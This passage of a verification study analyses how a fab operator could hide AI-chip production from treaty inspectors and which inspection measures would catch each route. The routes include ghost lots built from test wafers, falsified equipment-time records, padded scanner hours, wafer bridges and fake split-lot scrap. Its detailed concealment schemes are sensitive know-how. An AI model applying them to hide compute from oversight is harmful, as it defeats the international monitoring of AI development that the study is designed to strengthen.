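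| Masks | Each loading of a plate into a scanner, and its number of exposures | The exposure counts, or the existence of a second mask set |
| Test time | A map of working and dead dies for each wafer, and the ECIDs burned into them | The tester's log and the list of identifiers |

Recipe entries are by far the most numerous. According to IEEE, each machine's data should identify the machine, chamber, recipe, product and wafer, among other things. At a thousand steps per wafer, 300 ghost wafers a month would generate about 300,000 entries. To avoid leaving a gap in the log, the operator could relabel these entries as equipment tests instead of deleting them. An auditor would then have to notice that the same "test" wafers visited every machine on an AI chip's route, in the right order.

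Ghost lots also add exposures to the masks, which is a smaller but more telling trace. A standard scanner exposes an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, so an 814 mm² die takes up a whole exposure and a wafer needs at least 63 exposures per layer. For 300 ghost wafers a month, that is about 19,000 extra exposures on each mask. If the fab declares 5,000 AI wafers a month, its masks should show about 315,000 exposures per layer, and the ghost lots add 6 per cent. An inspectorate could use this figure only if it had its own counter on the scanner or the mask's container. Records of mask movements may be weaker evidence, because chipmakers' adoption of automated mask transport depends on their business model, according to IEEE. Where workers carry the masks, there may be no automatic log.

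### Buying blank wafers without declaring them

With 5 per cent lost on the way, the operator needs about 313 blank wafers a month. They would fit in thirteen boxes and weigh about 40 kilograms without packaging. The operator can't hide the purchase for long if it buys from a foreign supplier whose sales records the inspectorate can see. It could claim that the extra wafers broke or that it returned them as defective, but a genuine supplier would have a record of any returns.

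A state-backed operator could get blank wafers for ghost lots much more easily from a domestic maker, because the state can influence both the wafer maker's accounts and the fab's. According to RS Technologies' *Financial Results FY2026 1Q* (2026), an affiliate of this Japanese wafer company plans to be able to make 250,000 new 300 mm wafers a month in China by 2028. Ghost lots for 100,000 dies would need little more than 0.1% of that plant's annual capacity. The plant is only an example of scale, and nothing suggests that it would take part in such a scheme. The domestic maker's wafers would also have to be good enough for leading-edge chips.

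Even so, the extra boxes have to enter the fab, and an inspector who counts deliveries at the loading dock will catch them whatever the supplier's accounts show, unless they are hidden inside other deliveries. A cheater would do better to use wafers that the inspector has already counted and expects to disappear.

### Test wafers as a source

Every fab has a large stock of non-product wafers, which it uses to check whether a machine is clean, to measure how thick a film the machine deposits, or to fill empty slots so that a process runs evenly. According to Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008), an article from an industry research consortium, modern fabs moved product wafers automatically and tracked them individually, but workers moved non-product wafers by hand "with only minimal tracking". The article also describes how fabs used the same wafer for several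 purposes, recycled it internally or sent it out for reclaiming, and downgraded it to less demanding work when its quality declined. They sometimes reassigned wafers that had already started on another flow.

The consortium wanted better tracking to save money. It recommended using the same software, identifiers and transport for both kinds of wafer, and replacing the sticky notes on carriers with electronic ones. Fabs have had almost two decades to adopt these recommendations, and the newest fabs have probably adopted many of them. But in its 2023 roadmap, IEEE still asks fabs to make information about non-product runs visible, mainly because those runs waste machine time.

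Published figures for the size of the stock are old. An article in Semiconductor Digest, from the time when large fabs used 200 mm wafers, gives accepted ratios ranging from one test wafer for every six product wafers to three for every product wafer. Test wafers would then make up 14 to 75 per cent of all wafers in use. The article adds that companies with more valuable products tend to use more test wafers.

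Reclaimers' capacity gives a rough modern figure. RS Technologies could reclaim 690,000 300 mm wafers a month in 2025 and estimates its share of the world market at 31 per cent. If its share of capacity is similar, the world can reclaim about 2.2 million a month. TechInsights' *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025* (2025) projected that the world's fabs could start more than 10 million such wafers a month. That makes about 22 reclaimed wafers for every 100 product wafers, or about 11,000 a month at the reference fab.

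This estimate combines a company's view of its own market share with two capacity figures, so it could easily be wrong by a third. It also leaves out new test wafers and any that fabs clean and reuse themselves. In the 200 mm era, reclaimed wafers made up 25 to 30 per cent of test wafers at a typical fab and 70 per cent at the best. Even if 70 per cent is now normal, the reference fab would use about 16,000 test wafers a month, about a quarter of all the wafers it processes. The 313 blanks for ghost lots are 2 per cent of those test wafers.

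### Three ways to use the test stock

The operator can print ghost chips directly on reclaimed wafers. RS Technologies' annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2026), explains how wafers are reclaimed. A fab runs monitor wafers alongside product wafers and pulls them out after particular steps to check the work. The reclaimer strips off the films, polishes, cleans and inspects the wafer, and returns it. It can do this ten to twenty times with one wafer. The company also buys used wafers, reclaims them and sells them to customers, so a fab can obtain reclaimed wafers beyond those it sent out.

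RS Technologies describes reclaimed wafers as nearly equal to new ones, but it has an interest in that claim, and the comparison is with new monitor wafers. Leading-edge chips need extremely flat and clean silicon, usually with a fresh crystal layer grown on top. A SEMI specification for reclaimed wafers names the 180 and 130 nm generations, which are about two decades older than the processes behind today's AI chips. The number of working AI dies a reclaimed wafer would yield is therefore uncertain. If the yield fell by half, the operator would need about 600 ghost wafers a month instead of 300. The test stock could still supply them, but all the other traces would double.

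A fab operator can get blank wafers for ghost lots by understating how many of its test wafers it reclaims. Suppose the reference fab declares that it reclaims 70 per cent of its 16,000 monthly test wafers and buys 4,800 new ones. If it actually reclaims 72 per cent, it needs only 4,480 new wafers, which leaves 320 for ghost lots. Every delivery is genuine and passes inspection at the dock. The only false figure is the reclaim rate, which varies from fab to fab and which no outsider would know to within two percentage points. The operator would have to buy these wafers at a grade fit for chips, but an auditor might not find the expense strange, because Semiconductor Digest reports that non-product wafers are almost the same quality as production wafers.

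The last option is to book the product lot itself as test wafers. The MES then shows monitors or an engineering experiment instead of a lot of AI chips, and at the end the operator records the wafers as used up. This needs the least forgery, since the carrier, the moves and the recipes can all stay in the records under the false label. Engineering lots make the best cover, because engineers run experimental wafers with full chip patterns through most of the process. Plain monitor wafers are a poor disguise because they usually visit a few machines and are then stripped of their films, so a "monitor" with forty printed layers has no good explanation.

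In all these cases, the operator can blame wear for the missing wafers. Each reclaim removes some silicon, and *Reclaiming Wafers*, by the reclaiming company Pure Wafer, explains that a wafer eventually becomes too thin to use and the fab has to replace it. The operator can therefore report that 300 more wafers a month wore out. Inspectors could ask to see the worn-out wafers, but only if the agreement's rules on scrap cover test wafers as well as failed products.

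Wafer thickness can also help inspectors. A new 300 mm wafer is about 775 micrometres thick, so a half-finished AI wafer that is clearly thinner has probably been used before and reclaimed. This check is quick, but it reveals only ghost chips made on reclaimed wafers, and it works only until the wafer is ground thinner, as usually happens before packaging.

### Laser marks on wafers

A wafer can carry an identifying mark when it leaves its maker. SEMI (1997), specification T7, defines a small machine-readable mark made of dots on the back of 300 mm wafers, and assumes that a laser will make it. The specification covers plain polished wafers, wafers with an added crystal layer and wafers that already carry a pattern. According to the software vendor Barcodesoft, the mark under an earlier version of the standard contains an eight-character identity assigned by the wafer's supplier, a two-character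 supplier code and two check characters.

These marks can't prove that a wafer is legitimate. The check characters catch misreadings, but anyone who knows the formula can calculate them, as Barcodesoft's product does automatically. A fab can also do its own marking. Fresonke (1994), in *In-fab identification of silicon wafers with clean, laser marked barcodes*, describes how AT&T marked individual wafers inside its own cleanrooms. Reclaiming also interrupts a mark's history. The consortium article in Semiconductor Digest called for reclaimers to write the old identity back in the same place, but allowed them to follow the chipmaker's instructions where the old mark was illegible. A cheating chipmaker could therefore choose the new number for those wafers.

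A mark is more useful when inspectors can compare it with a list that the operator doesn't control. Suppose suppliers send the inspectorate the identities of all wafers they ship to the fab. An inspector who opens a suspicious carrier can then read 25 marks and look them up:

- If the supplier never issued the number, somebody forged the mark.
- If the supplier sold the wafer to another customer, the fab obtained it by an undeclared route.
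- If another wafer in the fab has the same number, the inspector has found a duplicate lot.
- If the fab had reported the wafer as worn out, it came from the test stock.

With foreign suppliers this would be a strong check. A domestic supplier under the state's control could leave ghost wafers off its list, but any that inspectors found would then carry numbers that no supplier had reported issuing. The supplier could also add them to the list later if it learned of the discovery in time, so the inspectorate would have to collect the lists before its visits. Reclaimers would have to take part too, but their number is manageable. SEMI counted 22 in its report on 2018, nine of them based in Japan.

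### Sampling from the list and sampling from the floor

Inspectors can check a random sample from the operator's own list to confirm that the listed lots exist, but even checking every entry would miss a ghost lot, because it is not on the list.

Auditors who count a warehouse's stock face the same problem, so they check in both directions. They pick items from the books and look for them on the shelves, which exposes recorded stock that doesn't exist. They also pick items from the shelves and look for them in the books, which exposes stock that nobody recorded. Fraud investigators usually worry about stock that doesn't exist, because companies like to exaggerate what they own, but inspectors verifying a chip agreement have to worry about unrecorded stock.

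*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addresses the same problem for finished chips. Shavit proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of an owner's AI chips for signs of a prohibited training run. He adds supply-chain monitoring because an owner could otherwise acquire chips secretly and understate the total, keeping the chips used for that run out of the sample. Inspectors looking for ghost lots don't need to search a whole country, because the lots have to be in the same building as the declared ones.

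To sample from the floor, inspectors first make their own map of every place that can hold a carrier: storage shelves, buffers under the ceiling tracks, the loading ports of machines, carts and cupboards. They then pick places at random and inspect any carriers there. They read each carrier's tag, have its wafers counted and their marks read in a machine that keeps them clean, and look at the pattern under a microscope. They look up what the carrier should contain in the MES only after these checks.

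Before the inspectors choose a carrier, the operator should give them a complete lot list that it can no longer change. Otherwise, someone with access to the hidden books can add an entry within minutes of learning which carrier they chose. If the operator considers the list too sensitive, it could instead give them a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered a line.

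If inspectors always recognise a ghost lot when they open its carrier, the chance of finding at least one in a year at the reference fab is:

| Carriers opened each month | 36 ghost lots present (100,000 dies a year) | 4 ghost lots present (10,000 dies a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 94 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 100 | over 99 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 360 | over 99 per cent | 95 per cent |

Sampling forty carriers a month is a modest burden, so floor sampling could probably deter the larger scheme by itself. The smaller scheme is much harder to deter, because it would require sampling 360 carriers a month, about 6 per cent of those in the building, which would interfere noticeably with production. These results are also upper limits, since an operator with a day's warning could move four carriers to an unmapped room or leave them inside machines. Inspectors would need to arrive without notice,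 stop the overhead vehicles while they draw samples, and search for rooms missing from the building plan. Certain production steps must follow each other within hours, so a complete stop would damage some wafers and give the operator a legitimate reason to resist long freezes.

Inspectors may also fail to recognize a ghost lot when they see one. The mismatch is obvious if the lot has no entry or a copied identity, or if the operator keeps a second set of books and the inspectors already hold the false list. But a lot booked as an engineering experiment does appear on the list, and only the wafers can show that the entry is false. An inspector has to see that they carry complete AI dies, then ask what the experiment was and where the last fifty such lots went.

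### Which measures catch a ghost lot

Floor sampling is the most reliable way to detect ghost lots, because the operator can falsify any record but still has to keep the wafers somewhere. Wafer-start accounting works if the operator brings undeclared boxes in past an inspector, but not if the wafers come from the test stock and inspectors count only new product wafers. To close that gap, inspectors would have to track every blank, including test wafers and trips to and from the reclaimer, until someone witnesses its destruction. At the reference fab, they would have to track some 16,000 test-wafer uses a month as carefully as 50,000 product starts.

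A ghost lot would also show up under mask control if the inspectorate counts exposures itself and the operator has no undeclared second mask set. The extra exposures would equal about 6 per cent of declared AI production for the larger scheme but only 0.6 per cent for the smaller one, and reprinted layers and engineering work could easily hide an excess that small.

A log audit catches the first two forms if the operator is careless. A lot with no MES entry still appears in the machines' own logs, and a duplicate lot leaves repeated entries that a single lot could not produce. The audit fails if the operator keeps a thorough set of false records. Utility metering is unlikely to detect an increase of only 0.6 per cent in wafers.

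Witnessing scrap destruction will not reveal ghost wafers that never entered the accounts, because nobody expects to see them destroyed. A die ID registry misses them for a similar reason, until somebody finds a ghost chip in use and sees that its identifier is either missing from the registry or shared with another chip. That may happen years after the chip left the fab, whereas exit monitoring might catch the finished wafers as they leave.

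## After-hours runs and unreported tool time

An operator that keeps a ghost lot out of the wafer records still has to account for the machine time used to process it. Leading fabs work around the clock to pay for their machines, so they have no quiet nights when a crew could run the line for itself, as in popular accounts of factory fraud. In a declared fab, "after hours" means either hours when no inspector is on site or machine time that the operator records as idle, maintenance or engineering time.

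The inspectors' absence gives the operator only limited help, because a wafer spends about three months in processing and a hidden lot is therefore in the building during every visit. If inspectors were on the floor for 40 hours a week and the operator moved hidden lots only in the other 128, each lot would take about 118 days instead of 90. At the 143 lots a year needed for 100,000 hidden dies, about 46 lots would be in the building at any moment instead of 36, which would make them easier to find by opening carriers. Some steps also have to follow each other within hours, so the operator couldn't always pause a lot when an inspector arrives. Falsifying the record of machine time would probably help the operator more than working only when inspectors are away.

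### Six equipment states and what each could hide

Most fabs describe machine time using E10, a standard SEMI first published in 1986. It divides all of a machine's time into six non-overlapping states. FabTime (2009), a newsletter from a company that sells software to fab managers, explains them using the 2004 edition, and the current edition still has six states. The last column of the table analyzes how an operator could misuse each state and doesn't come from the standard.

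| State | What belongs in it | How it could cover a hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Processing wafers, including rework and engineering runs done alongside production | The operator books hidden wafers as rework, or exaggerates how long declared wafers take |
| Standby | The machine could run but has no staff, wafers or supporting equipment | The operator deletes the run, so the machine looks idle |
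| Engineering | Experiments, such as characterising a process or testing software | The operator calls the hidden lot an experiment |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned maintenance, replacing consumables, setup | The operator overstates the length of a job and runs wafers in the extra time |
| Unscheduled downtime | Repairs, waiting for repairs, and checks afterwards | The operator does the same with a breakdown |
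| Nonscheduled | Shifts without staff and factory shutdowns | Very little, since a leading fab rarely closes |

Engineering time is the best category for hiding undeclared runs, because the machine really is processing wafers and its power use, gas use and wear all fit. Unusual activity fits too, since E10 describes engineering as use that may be "not indicative of normal production", according to INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* INFICON, which supplies fab software, recommends that fabs log time as downtime whenever production couldn't have used the machine, even if engineers were working on it. It suggests a separate sub-state for this, such as "down-engineering". Two honest fabs could therefore put the same hour in different categories. Inspectors would need each fab's classification rules in writing before their first visit. Otherwise, the operator could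 choose whichever rule suits it when they ask.

Staff have to supply some of the information for E10, but machines can also send their status automatically. Under SEMI's E116 standard, first published in 2002, a machine sends each change of state to the fab's host computer, chamber by chamber, with the time spent in each state. The standard was meant to prevent late or wrong entries by staff, but comparing its data with the E10 record would also expose deliberate false entries. Critical Manufacturing's *E116 Process State Model*, which documents a commercial MES, matches "busy" with E10's productive state, "idle" with standby and "blocked" with unscheduled downtime. If the E116 data show that a machine was busy at three in the morning and the fab's E10 record has it in standby, inspectors would have reason to question the record.

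The comparison has two weaknesses. It won't expose a hidden lot that the operator has booked as engineering, because a machine is just as busy with an experiment as with a product. The messages also go to the operator's own computer, where software could filter them, so inspectors would have to copy them at the machine.

### Scanner hours for the hidden wafers

Lithography is the natural place to look for hidden machine time, because the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners that print the finest layers are scarce. If a "pass" is one wafer's trip through an EUV scanner for one layer, the load for the reference fab works out as follows:

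1. 100,000 hidden dies need about 3,570 finished wafers.
2. At 20 EUV passes each, that is 71,400 passes.
3. At 150 wafers an hour, the passes take 476 scanner hours a year, or less than 80 minutes a day across the whole fab.
4. The same calculation for 600,000 declared wafers gives 80,000 hours.

The 20 and the 150 both need checking. In a blog post, Kandek (2026) estimates that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin processors takes about 2 million EUV passes. These cover some 55,000 wafers on a 3-nanometre process, 6,000 on a 5-nanometre process and 170,000 memory wafers. He doesn't say how many passes each type of wafer needs. If each memory wafer took four or five, the other wafers would average between 19 and 22. Twenty is therefore a reasonable figure for a chip like Rubin, but it depends on that guess about memory. The reference calculation is modelled on the H100, which uses an older process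 and probably needs fewer passes.

The figure of 150 wafers an hour is close to the specifications of earlier scanners. ASML specified at least 170 wafers an hour for its NXE:3400C at a light dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, and at least 135 at a dose of 30. Van Gerven, writing in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, says the later NXE:3600D processes 160 at the higher dose and the NXE:3800E over 220. But these are speeds for a machine that is running well. Kandek's estimate of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, if it means scanners working for a year, implies only about 65 passes an hour after stoppages, higher doses and other losses.

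| Passes per scanner hour | Hidden hours a year | Declared hours a year | Scanners needed for declared output, running without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 325 | 55,000 | 6 |
| 150 | 476 | 80,000 | 9 |
| 65 | 1,100 | 185,000 | 21 |

For planning, 65 is the better figure, so the hidden load is closer to 1,100 hours than to 476. The hidden wafers take up 0.6 per cent of declared scanner time in every row, because speed affects declared and hidden wafers alike. That share would rise if the fab's other products needed fewer passes. For example, it would be 1.1 per cent if nine-tenths of the declared wafers needed only ten passes each.

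An operator could hide either amount in ordinary downtime. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* gives ASML figures from 2019 showing that EUV scanners were available about 75 per cent of the time on average, or about 85 per cent for customers who put off upgrades. Current machines may be available more often. At 150 passes an hour and 85 per cent availability, the reference fab would need eleven scanners, which together would be down for some 14,500 hours a year. To hide 476 hours, the operator would have to report downtime of 15.5 per cent instead of 15.

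The operator could also hide the hours without inventing any downtime. If the scanners process 150 wafers an hour and the operator reports 149, the declared wafers appear to need 537 more hours than they do, which is enough to cover the hidden hours. An inspector timing a lot of 25 wafers would have to notice that it took ten minutes, four seconds less than the records show. The operator would have to stretch the recorded times of some 480,000 declared lot passes a year to match, but software could do that.

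All this assumes the fab has spare scanner time. PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E168 Standard Suite*, a software vendor's guide, points out that a fab can never recover production it loses at a bottleneck such as lithography. If the scanners are already fully used, each hidden wafer displaces a declared one, and a company that sells everything it makes would lose revenue, though a state that wants the chips may be willing to cover the loss.

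### Plant totals and single machine events

Meters on the fab's electricity and gas supplies could take years to reveal the extra work. Suppose that, after inspectors allow for weather, product mix and maintenance, monthly gas use per declared wafer still varies with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. They would then need about 120 months of readings to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a steady 0.6 per cent excess, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Even with half that variation, they would need two and a half years. Electricity readings would be less useful, because the cleanroom's air handling and cooling run whether or not an extra lot goes through, so the excess would be smaller than 0.6 per cent. Inspectors also need a baseline from a period without undeclared production. If the operator cheats from the first day, the baseline will already include the hidden wafers.

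Checking individual machines is more promising, because a hidden run that is a small part of the plant's activity is still a large event for the machine that does it. At 150 wafers an hour, a hidden lot of 25 wafers occupies a scanner for ten minutes at every pass, and in that time the scanner makes at least 1,575 exposures with a mask for an AI chip. In a year, 143 lots make 2,860 passes, or about eight a day among roughly 1,300 declared ones. If the official record shows the scanner idle during one of these passes, rounding error or weather cannot explain the discrepancy.

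Etching machines, and many of those that deposit films, treat wafers in sealed chambers, often with a plasma sustained by a radio-frequency generator, while valves feed in process gases. Generator power and gas flow during a period recorded as standby would contradict the record. An inspectorate could put its own meters on a sample of chambers and could tell when they were running, without knowing the recipe.

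Hidden runs also add wear to the equipment. SEMI has added measures of work to E10, including hours of operation for radio-frequency generators and pulse counts for the lasers in some older types of scanner. Inspectors could read these counters on two visits and compare the increase with the declared workload. If the operator spreads hidden wafers over all eleven scanners, each counter runs about 0.6 per cent high, which nobody would notice. If it uses one scanner with a trusted crew, fewer people know, but that machine does about 6.5 per cent more work than its records show.

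Spare parts are weaker evidence. An extra 0.6 per cent of wear means roughly one additional part for every 170 the fab already buys, which would be hard to notice because fabs order parts irregularly and keep stocks. A foreign equipment maker's sales and service records would be outside the operator's control, but they may not exist where they are most needed. US rules forbid Americans to service restricted equipment, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), so a fab under export controls may see few foreign engineers.

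The most thorough audit would check a complete record of each machine's time against a complete record of each lot's. E10 covers every minute of a machine's life, and the E168 standard, as PDF Solutions describes it, divides a lot's entire stay in the fab into segments with no gaps between them. Every busy minute on a machine should then match some lot's processing time. If the operator deletes a hidden run from the lot records, the machine's record still shows busy minutes that match no lot. To hide them, the operator has to falsify the machine's record too or invent a lot to account for them, which is the fake experiment again.

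### Undeclared machines, rooms and wafer bridges

An operator can try to evade these comparisons by doing some of the work on machines the inspectors don't know about. Baker proposed a search for undeclared equipment, and the scanner figures suggest it should start with EUV scanners. At 65 passes an hour, one undeclared scanner could print the EUV layers of about 28,000 wafers a year, eight times as many as 100,000 hidden dies require. Such a scanner is hard to hide because there are so few of them. Kandek counts about 300 in use worldwide, and ASML, the only maker, ships about 70 a year, so an inspectorate with access to its sales records could try to account for every one.

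Etching, deposition and cleaning machines are more numerous than scanners and come from several makers, so a hidden room would more likely hold them, while the operator kept using declared scanners for the printing. That would remove many of the unexplained events from the declared machines' logs but wouldn't reduce the scanner hours. Older scanners complicate this, because Chinese fabs can't import EUV machines and have to print fine layers with repeated passes on earlier types, which are much more common.

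Patel and colleagues of the research firm SemiAnalysis describe two ways a buyer can get around limits on where a machine may be used. It can have the machine delivered to a warehouse and later move it into any fab, or it can install the machine in an unrestricted fab and bring the wafers to it. They reported in October 2024 that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had joined two of its fabs with a wafer bridge, an enclosed link with an automated overhead track that carries wafers between buildings. The United States had put one building on its Entity List, a register of restricted buyers, because it made advanced chips. The other could still import many American machines because it was supposed to make only older kinds of chips. Patel and colleagues argue that the two were effectively one fab.

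Two letters from members of Congress repeated the claim within six weeks. McCaul (2024), in *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement*, identified the restricted building as SMIC South, asked for checks on all SMIC facilities, and cited SemiAnalysis as his source. The second letter, in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules* (2024), complained that a new rule still let American firms supply fabs with such bridges or tunnels, and attributed the SMIC case to "a recent report". The letters therefore don't independently confirm the bridge, and none of the three documents establishes what crossed it. Patel and colleagues reasonably ask whether anyone believes that the two fabs share nothing, but the question isn't evidence of sharing.

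The dispute was about imported machines, but a bridge would also make a production count unreliable. Hidden wafers could cross to a neighbouring fab for etching or cleaning, and the machine time would appear only in the neighbour's logs. Finished wafers could leave the same way and avoid the gates that inspectors watch. BIS, the American agency that administers export controls, explains that a fabrication "facility" under its rules is a building where production at the restricted level takes place. If an agreement on chip production borrowed that definition, a state could declare one building and leave the one next door outside inspection.

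A declared fab should therefore include every building that wafers can reach without passing an inspected gate. Even this definition may be too narrow. Patel and colleagues found an unlisted company building a cleanroom across the street from a listed chipmaker, and a new fab next door to SMIC. The undeclared wafers made each month weigh about 40 kilograms, so if nobody watches the street, they could be moved between buildings on a trolley, without a bridge.

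### The third shift in commercial manufacturing

A contract factory might make uncounted copies of a buyer's product for itself. Buyers call this the third-shift problem, after the night shift when it might happen, and researchers who study chip piracy also call it over-building. In *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication*, El Massad, Zhang and colleagues (2017) explain that a foundry, which needs the full layout of a chip to manufacture it, can make additional copies and sell them on the black market.

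In a defence called logic locking, the designer adds extra gates to the circuit so that the chip works only after someone loads a secret key, which the foundry doesn't have. An early version also gave each chip a unique key to prevent over-building, so the designer could count working chips by how many it had activated. But El Massad and colleagues recovered a significant fraction of the key bits from locked designs without a working chip to compare them with, and proposed a stronger scheme in response. Locking might help where a foreign company designed the AI chip, but not where the designer belongs to the state that is cheating.

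After-hours runs are feared more often than they are documented. Bunnie Studios' *On MicroSD Problems* describes one suspicious case, reported by Andrew Huang, an engineer at the gadget company Chumby. In December 2009 an unusual number of Chumby's devices failed during assembly, and all of them contained Kingston memory cards with the same lot code. Chumby had about a thousand cards with this code, from an authorised distributor, although on normal cards the code changed with every tray of 96. In the suspect cards' electronic records, the date field was blank, and one card's serial number was 2,400, compared with more than 2.6 billion on a normal card.

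Huang considers very low serial numbers a typical sign of what he calls the ghost shift, in which a worker runs the production machine late at night without reporting it, often using material that should have been scrapped. He bought about ten more cards, mostly in Shenzhen's markets, and dissolved several samples in acid to look at the chips. The irregular Kingston card had the same controller chip as an obvious fake, but its memory chip came from the Toshiba and SanDisk factory, like those in the other Kingston cards. Kingston insisted that the cards were authentic, exchanged them, and never explained the numbers. Huang declined to call the card a fake. Pham (2010) noted in *Bad memory card?*, a Los Angeles Times blog article, that nobody had explained how Kingston got the cards.

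The case confirms that irregular cards reached a buyer through an official channel, but the ghost shift remains Huang's suspicion. Assembling a memory card takes far fewer machines than making a wafer, so one worker with a key to the building might manage it. These cards could be identified as irregular because whoever made them filled in the identifier fields carelessly, and a state-backed fab would be more careful. Huang also found the problem only because the cards failed in a customer's factory, whereas a state that puts hidden AI chips into its own data centre has no customer to complain.

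### Which measures an after-hours run trips

Auditing tool logs is the measure best suited to this pathway, but whether it works depends on how the operator books the time. If a run is booked as standby, the audit catches it when inspectors obtain the machines' own status messages, which show that the machine was busy. The audit also catches a run hidden in an overlong repair if the log shows wafers passing through. It misses a run that the operator books as engineering time with consistent entries.

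Mask control can help expose chip production disguised as an experiment. An experiment on one process step doesn't require printing every layer of an AI chip, so inspectors can spot a fake one if they have their own record of which masks the scanner used and how often.

Metering the whole plant's utilities would not reveal an undeclared run. Meters on individual chambers would reveal it if the operator had recorded the chamber as idle, but not if the operator had labeled the run as engineering, because the readings would be consistent with that label. Sampling wafers on the fab floor works whatever the label, unless the wafers are waiting in an undeclared room or across a bridge.

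Wafer-start accounting, witnessed scrap destruction and a die ID registry are as effective against after-hours runs as against any other ghost lot. So is exit monitoring, provided that the inspectors have found every bridge, tunnel and side door.

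## Split lots and inflated scrap

Ghost lots and after-hours runs require the operator to hide months of processing. The operator can avoid nearly all of that concealment by starting wafers openly, running them under their true numbers, and writing them off just before they would count as output. This is possible because engineers in a fab split lots and scrap faulty wafers every day. Once the records show that three wafers were split from their lot and failed, those wafers stop counting as production and nobody expects to see them again.

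### Why fabs split lots

Rework is one reason fabs split lots. Fabs allow it only at the printing stage, according to *An integrated dispatching rule with on‐line rework consideration in wafer fabrication* (2009). If four wafers in a lot of 25 carry a misaligned pattern, the fab splits those four off for reprinting.

Engineers also split lots to run experiments. Critical Manufacturing's *General Semiconductor Model*, a guide to setting up MES software, describes an experiment as a controlled deviation from the standard process, in which engineers can give chosen groups of wafers a different recipe. The rest of the lot serves as the comparison.

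Fabs also split lots because of quality problems. yieldWerx's *What Is Lot On Hold?*, a software vendor's guide, lists abnormal test results, high failure rates, faulty equipment and mask errors among the reasons for stopping a lot. Engineers then decide whether to release, retest or scrap it. If only a few wafers look bad, they can split those off so the others can continue. A fab may also split a lot when a customer urgently needs ten wafers, sending those ahead as a small priority lot while the other fifteen in the lot follow at normal speed.

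Fabs can also merge lots for convenience. *Multiproduct Lot Merging–Splitting Algorithms for Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication* (Bang, Kim and Choi, 2012) studies fabs that merge lots with the same route and conditions for several steps, then split them back into the original lots.

Wafers therefore move between lots often. *Sorter Automatic Operations in A 300mm Fab* (2002), by Wang, Ho and colleagues at TSMC, put sorting and merging wafers at 20 to 30 per cent of a fab's daily labour. They wanted to automate the job, and machines presumably do most of it now. But fabs still split lots, so a few extra splits attract little attention.

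### How the records follow parents and children

When a lot is split, the original is called the parent and the part that leaves it is called the child. *System and method for split lot ID naming*, a TSMC patent by Hsieh, describes the usual numbering. If lot A12345.1 is split, one part keeps that number and the other becomes A12345.2. The MES also keeps a record for each wafer, including its position in the carrier.

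The arithmetic of a single split is simple, because the parent's wafers before the split must equal the wafers in parent and child afterwards. It becomes harder to follow when splits and merges pile up. Here is an invented history for one lot of 25:

| Event | Wafers in the parent | Wafers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Four wafers leave for reprinting | 21 | 4 in child .2 |
| Child .2 merges back | 25 | none |
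| Six wafers leave for an experiment | 19 | 6 in child .3 |
| Engineers put three of the six on hold | 19 | 3 in child .3, 3 in child .4 |
| Child .3 merges back | 22 | 3 in child .4 |
| The operator scraps child .4 | 22 | none |

At the end, 22 finished wafers and three scrapped ones make 25, so the wafer count balances. But the count is only correct if child .4 really went into the scrap bin, and by then its three wafers have belonged to three different lots.

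The operator can also hide wafers in such a history by leaving a child lot on hold indefinitely, although the number of held lots then grows. Another way is to use the software's correction functions. Critical Manufacturing (2025) lists Change Quantity and Change Product among the transactions in its MES, next to Split and Merge. An honest fab needs these corrections to fix mistakes, but each one changes a lot's recorded count or product without any wafer moving, so inspectors should ask for a list of every use.

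Wafers can also drop out of the records without a scrap entry. Hsieh explains that if lot A12345.1 is split in one plant, moves to a second and is split again there, each plant's software may name the new child lot A12345.2. The company-wide planning system can then track only one of the two groups. His patent fixes this by adding a letter for the plant, and TSMC applied for it in 2001, so current systems probably avoid the fault. A cheater could reintroduce it on purpose, particularly in two fabs joined by a wafer bridge. Inspectors would need the lot records from each plant's MES, because the company-wide list would omit one of the groups.

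AVEVA's factory software, which is used in many industries, lets a plant choose whether reworked parts get a new lot number always, never, or only when part of a lot needs rework. A fab that chose "never" could send wafers away for rework without creating a child lot for inspectors to follow.

### Three wafers leave a lot

Suppose the operator of the reference fab wants three AI wafers from one lot. It could proceed like this:

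1. The lot of 25 goes through about 950 of its thousand steps exactly as declared.
2. An engineer records an out-of-range measurement on three wafers and splits them into a child lot.
3. The child goes on hold. A day later the engineer enters a reason for the loss, marks the wafers as scrapped and closes the lot.
4. Workers put the three wafers into another carrier, together with the "scrapped" children of seven other lots. The MES knows the contents as 24 wafers in an engineering experiment.
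5. The false experiment goes through the last fifty steps, and the operator records its wafers as used up.

This scheme requires far less forgery than a ghost lot. At 3,570 wafers a year, a ghost-lot operator has to explain about 3.6 million machine entries. Here the operator has to explain only the entries for the last fifty steps, about 180,000 in all. The hidden wafers also spend four or five days on the floor under a false identity instead of three months, so only about 44 are in the building at any moment, and they fit in two carriers. Opening forty random carriers a month would have a 94 per cent chance of finding ghost lots within a year, but only about a 15 per cent chance of finding this scheme.

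The weak point is the number of false splits. Taking 3,570 wafers three at a time requires 1,190 false splits a year, or about 5 per cent of the reference fab's 24,000 lots. If only a tenth of the lots carry AI chips, the false splits affect about half of those lots. An operator could halve the number of incidents by taking six wafers at a time, but would then need a more serious excuse for each one.

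Wafers under a false identity would also have to pass the fab's own checks. In Wang and colleagues' system, a sorting machine reads the mark on the back of each wafer, and the software puts the lot on hold if the mark doesn't match the MES. The operator would have to switch this check off for the false experiment or edit the database. Most steps may not include this check, though. According to Critical Manufacturing's guide, comparing the occupied slots in a carrier with the MES can be cheaper and more reliable than reading every wafer's identity at each step. A carrier with 24 wafers in the expected 24 slots passes that comparison regardless of which wafers they are.

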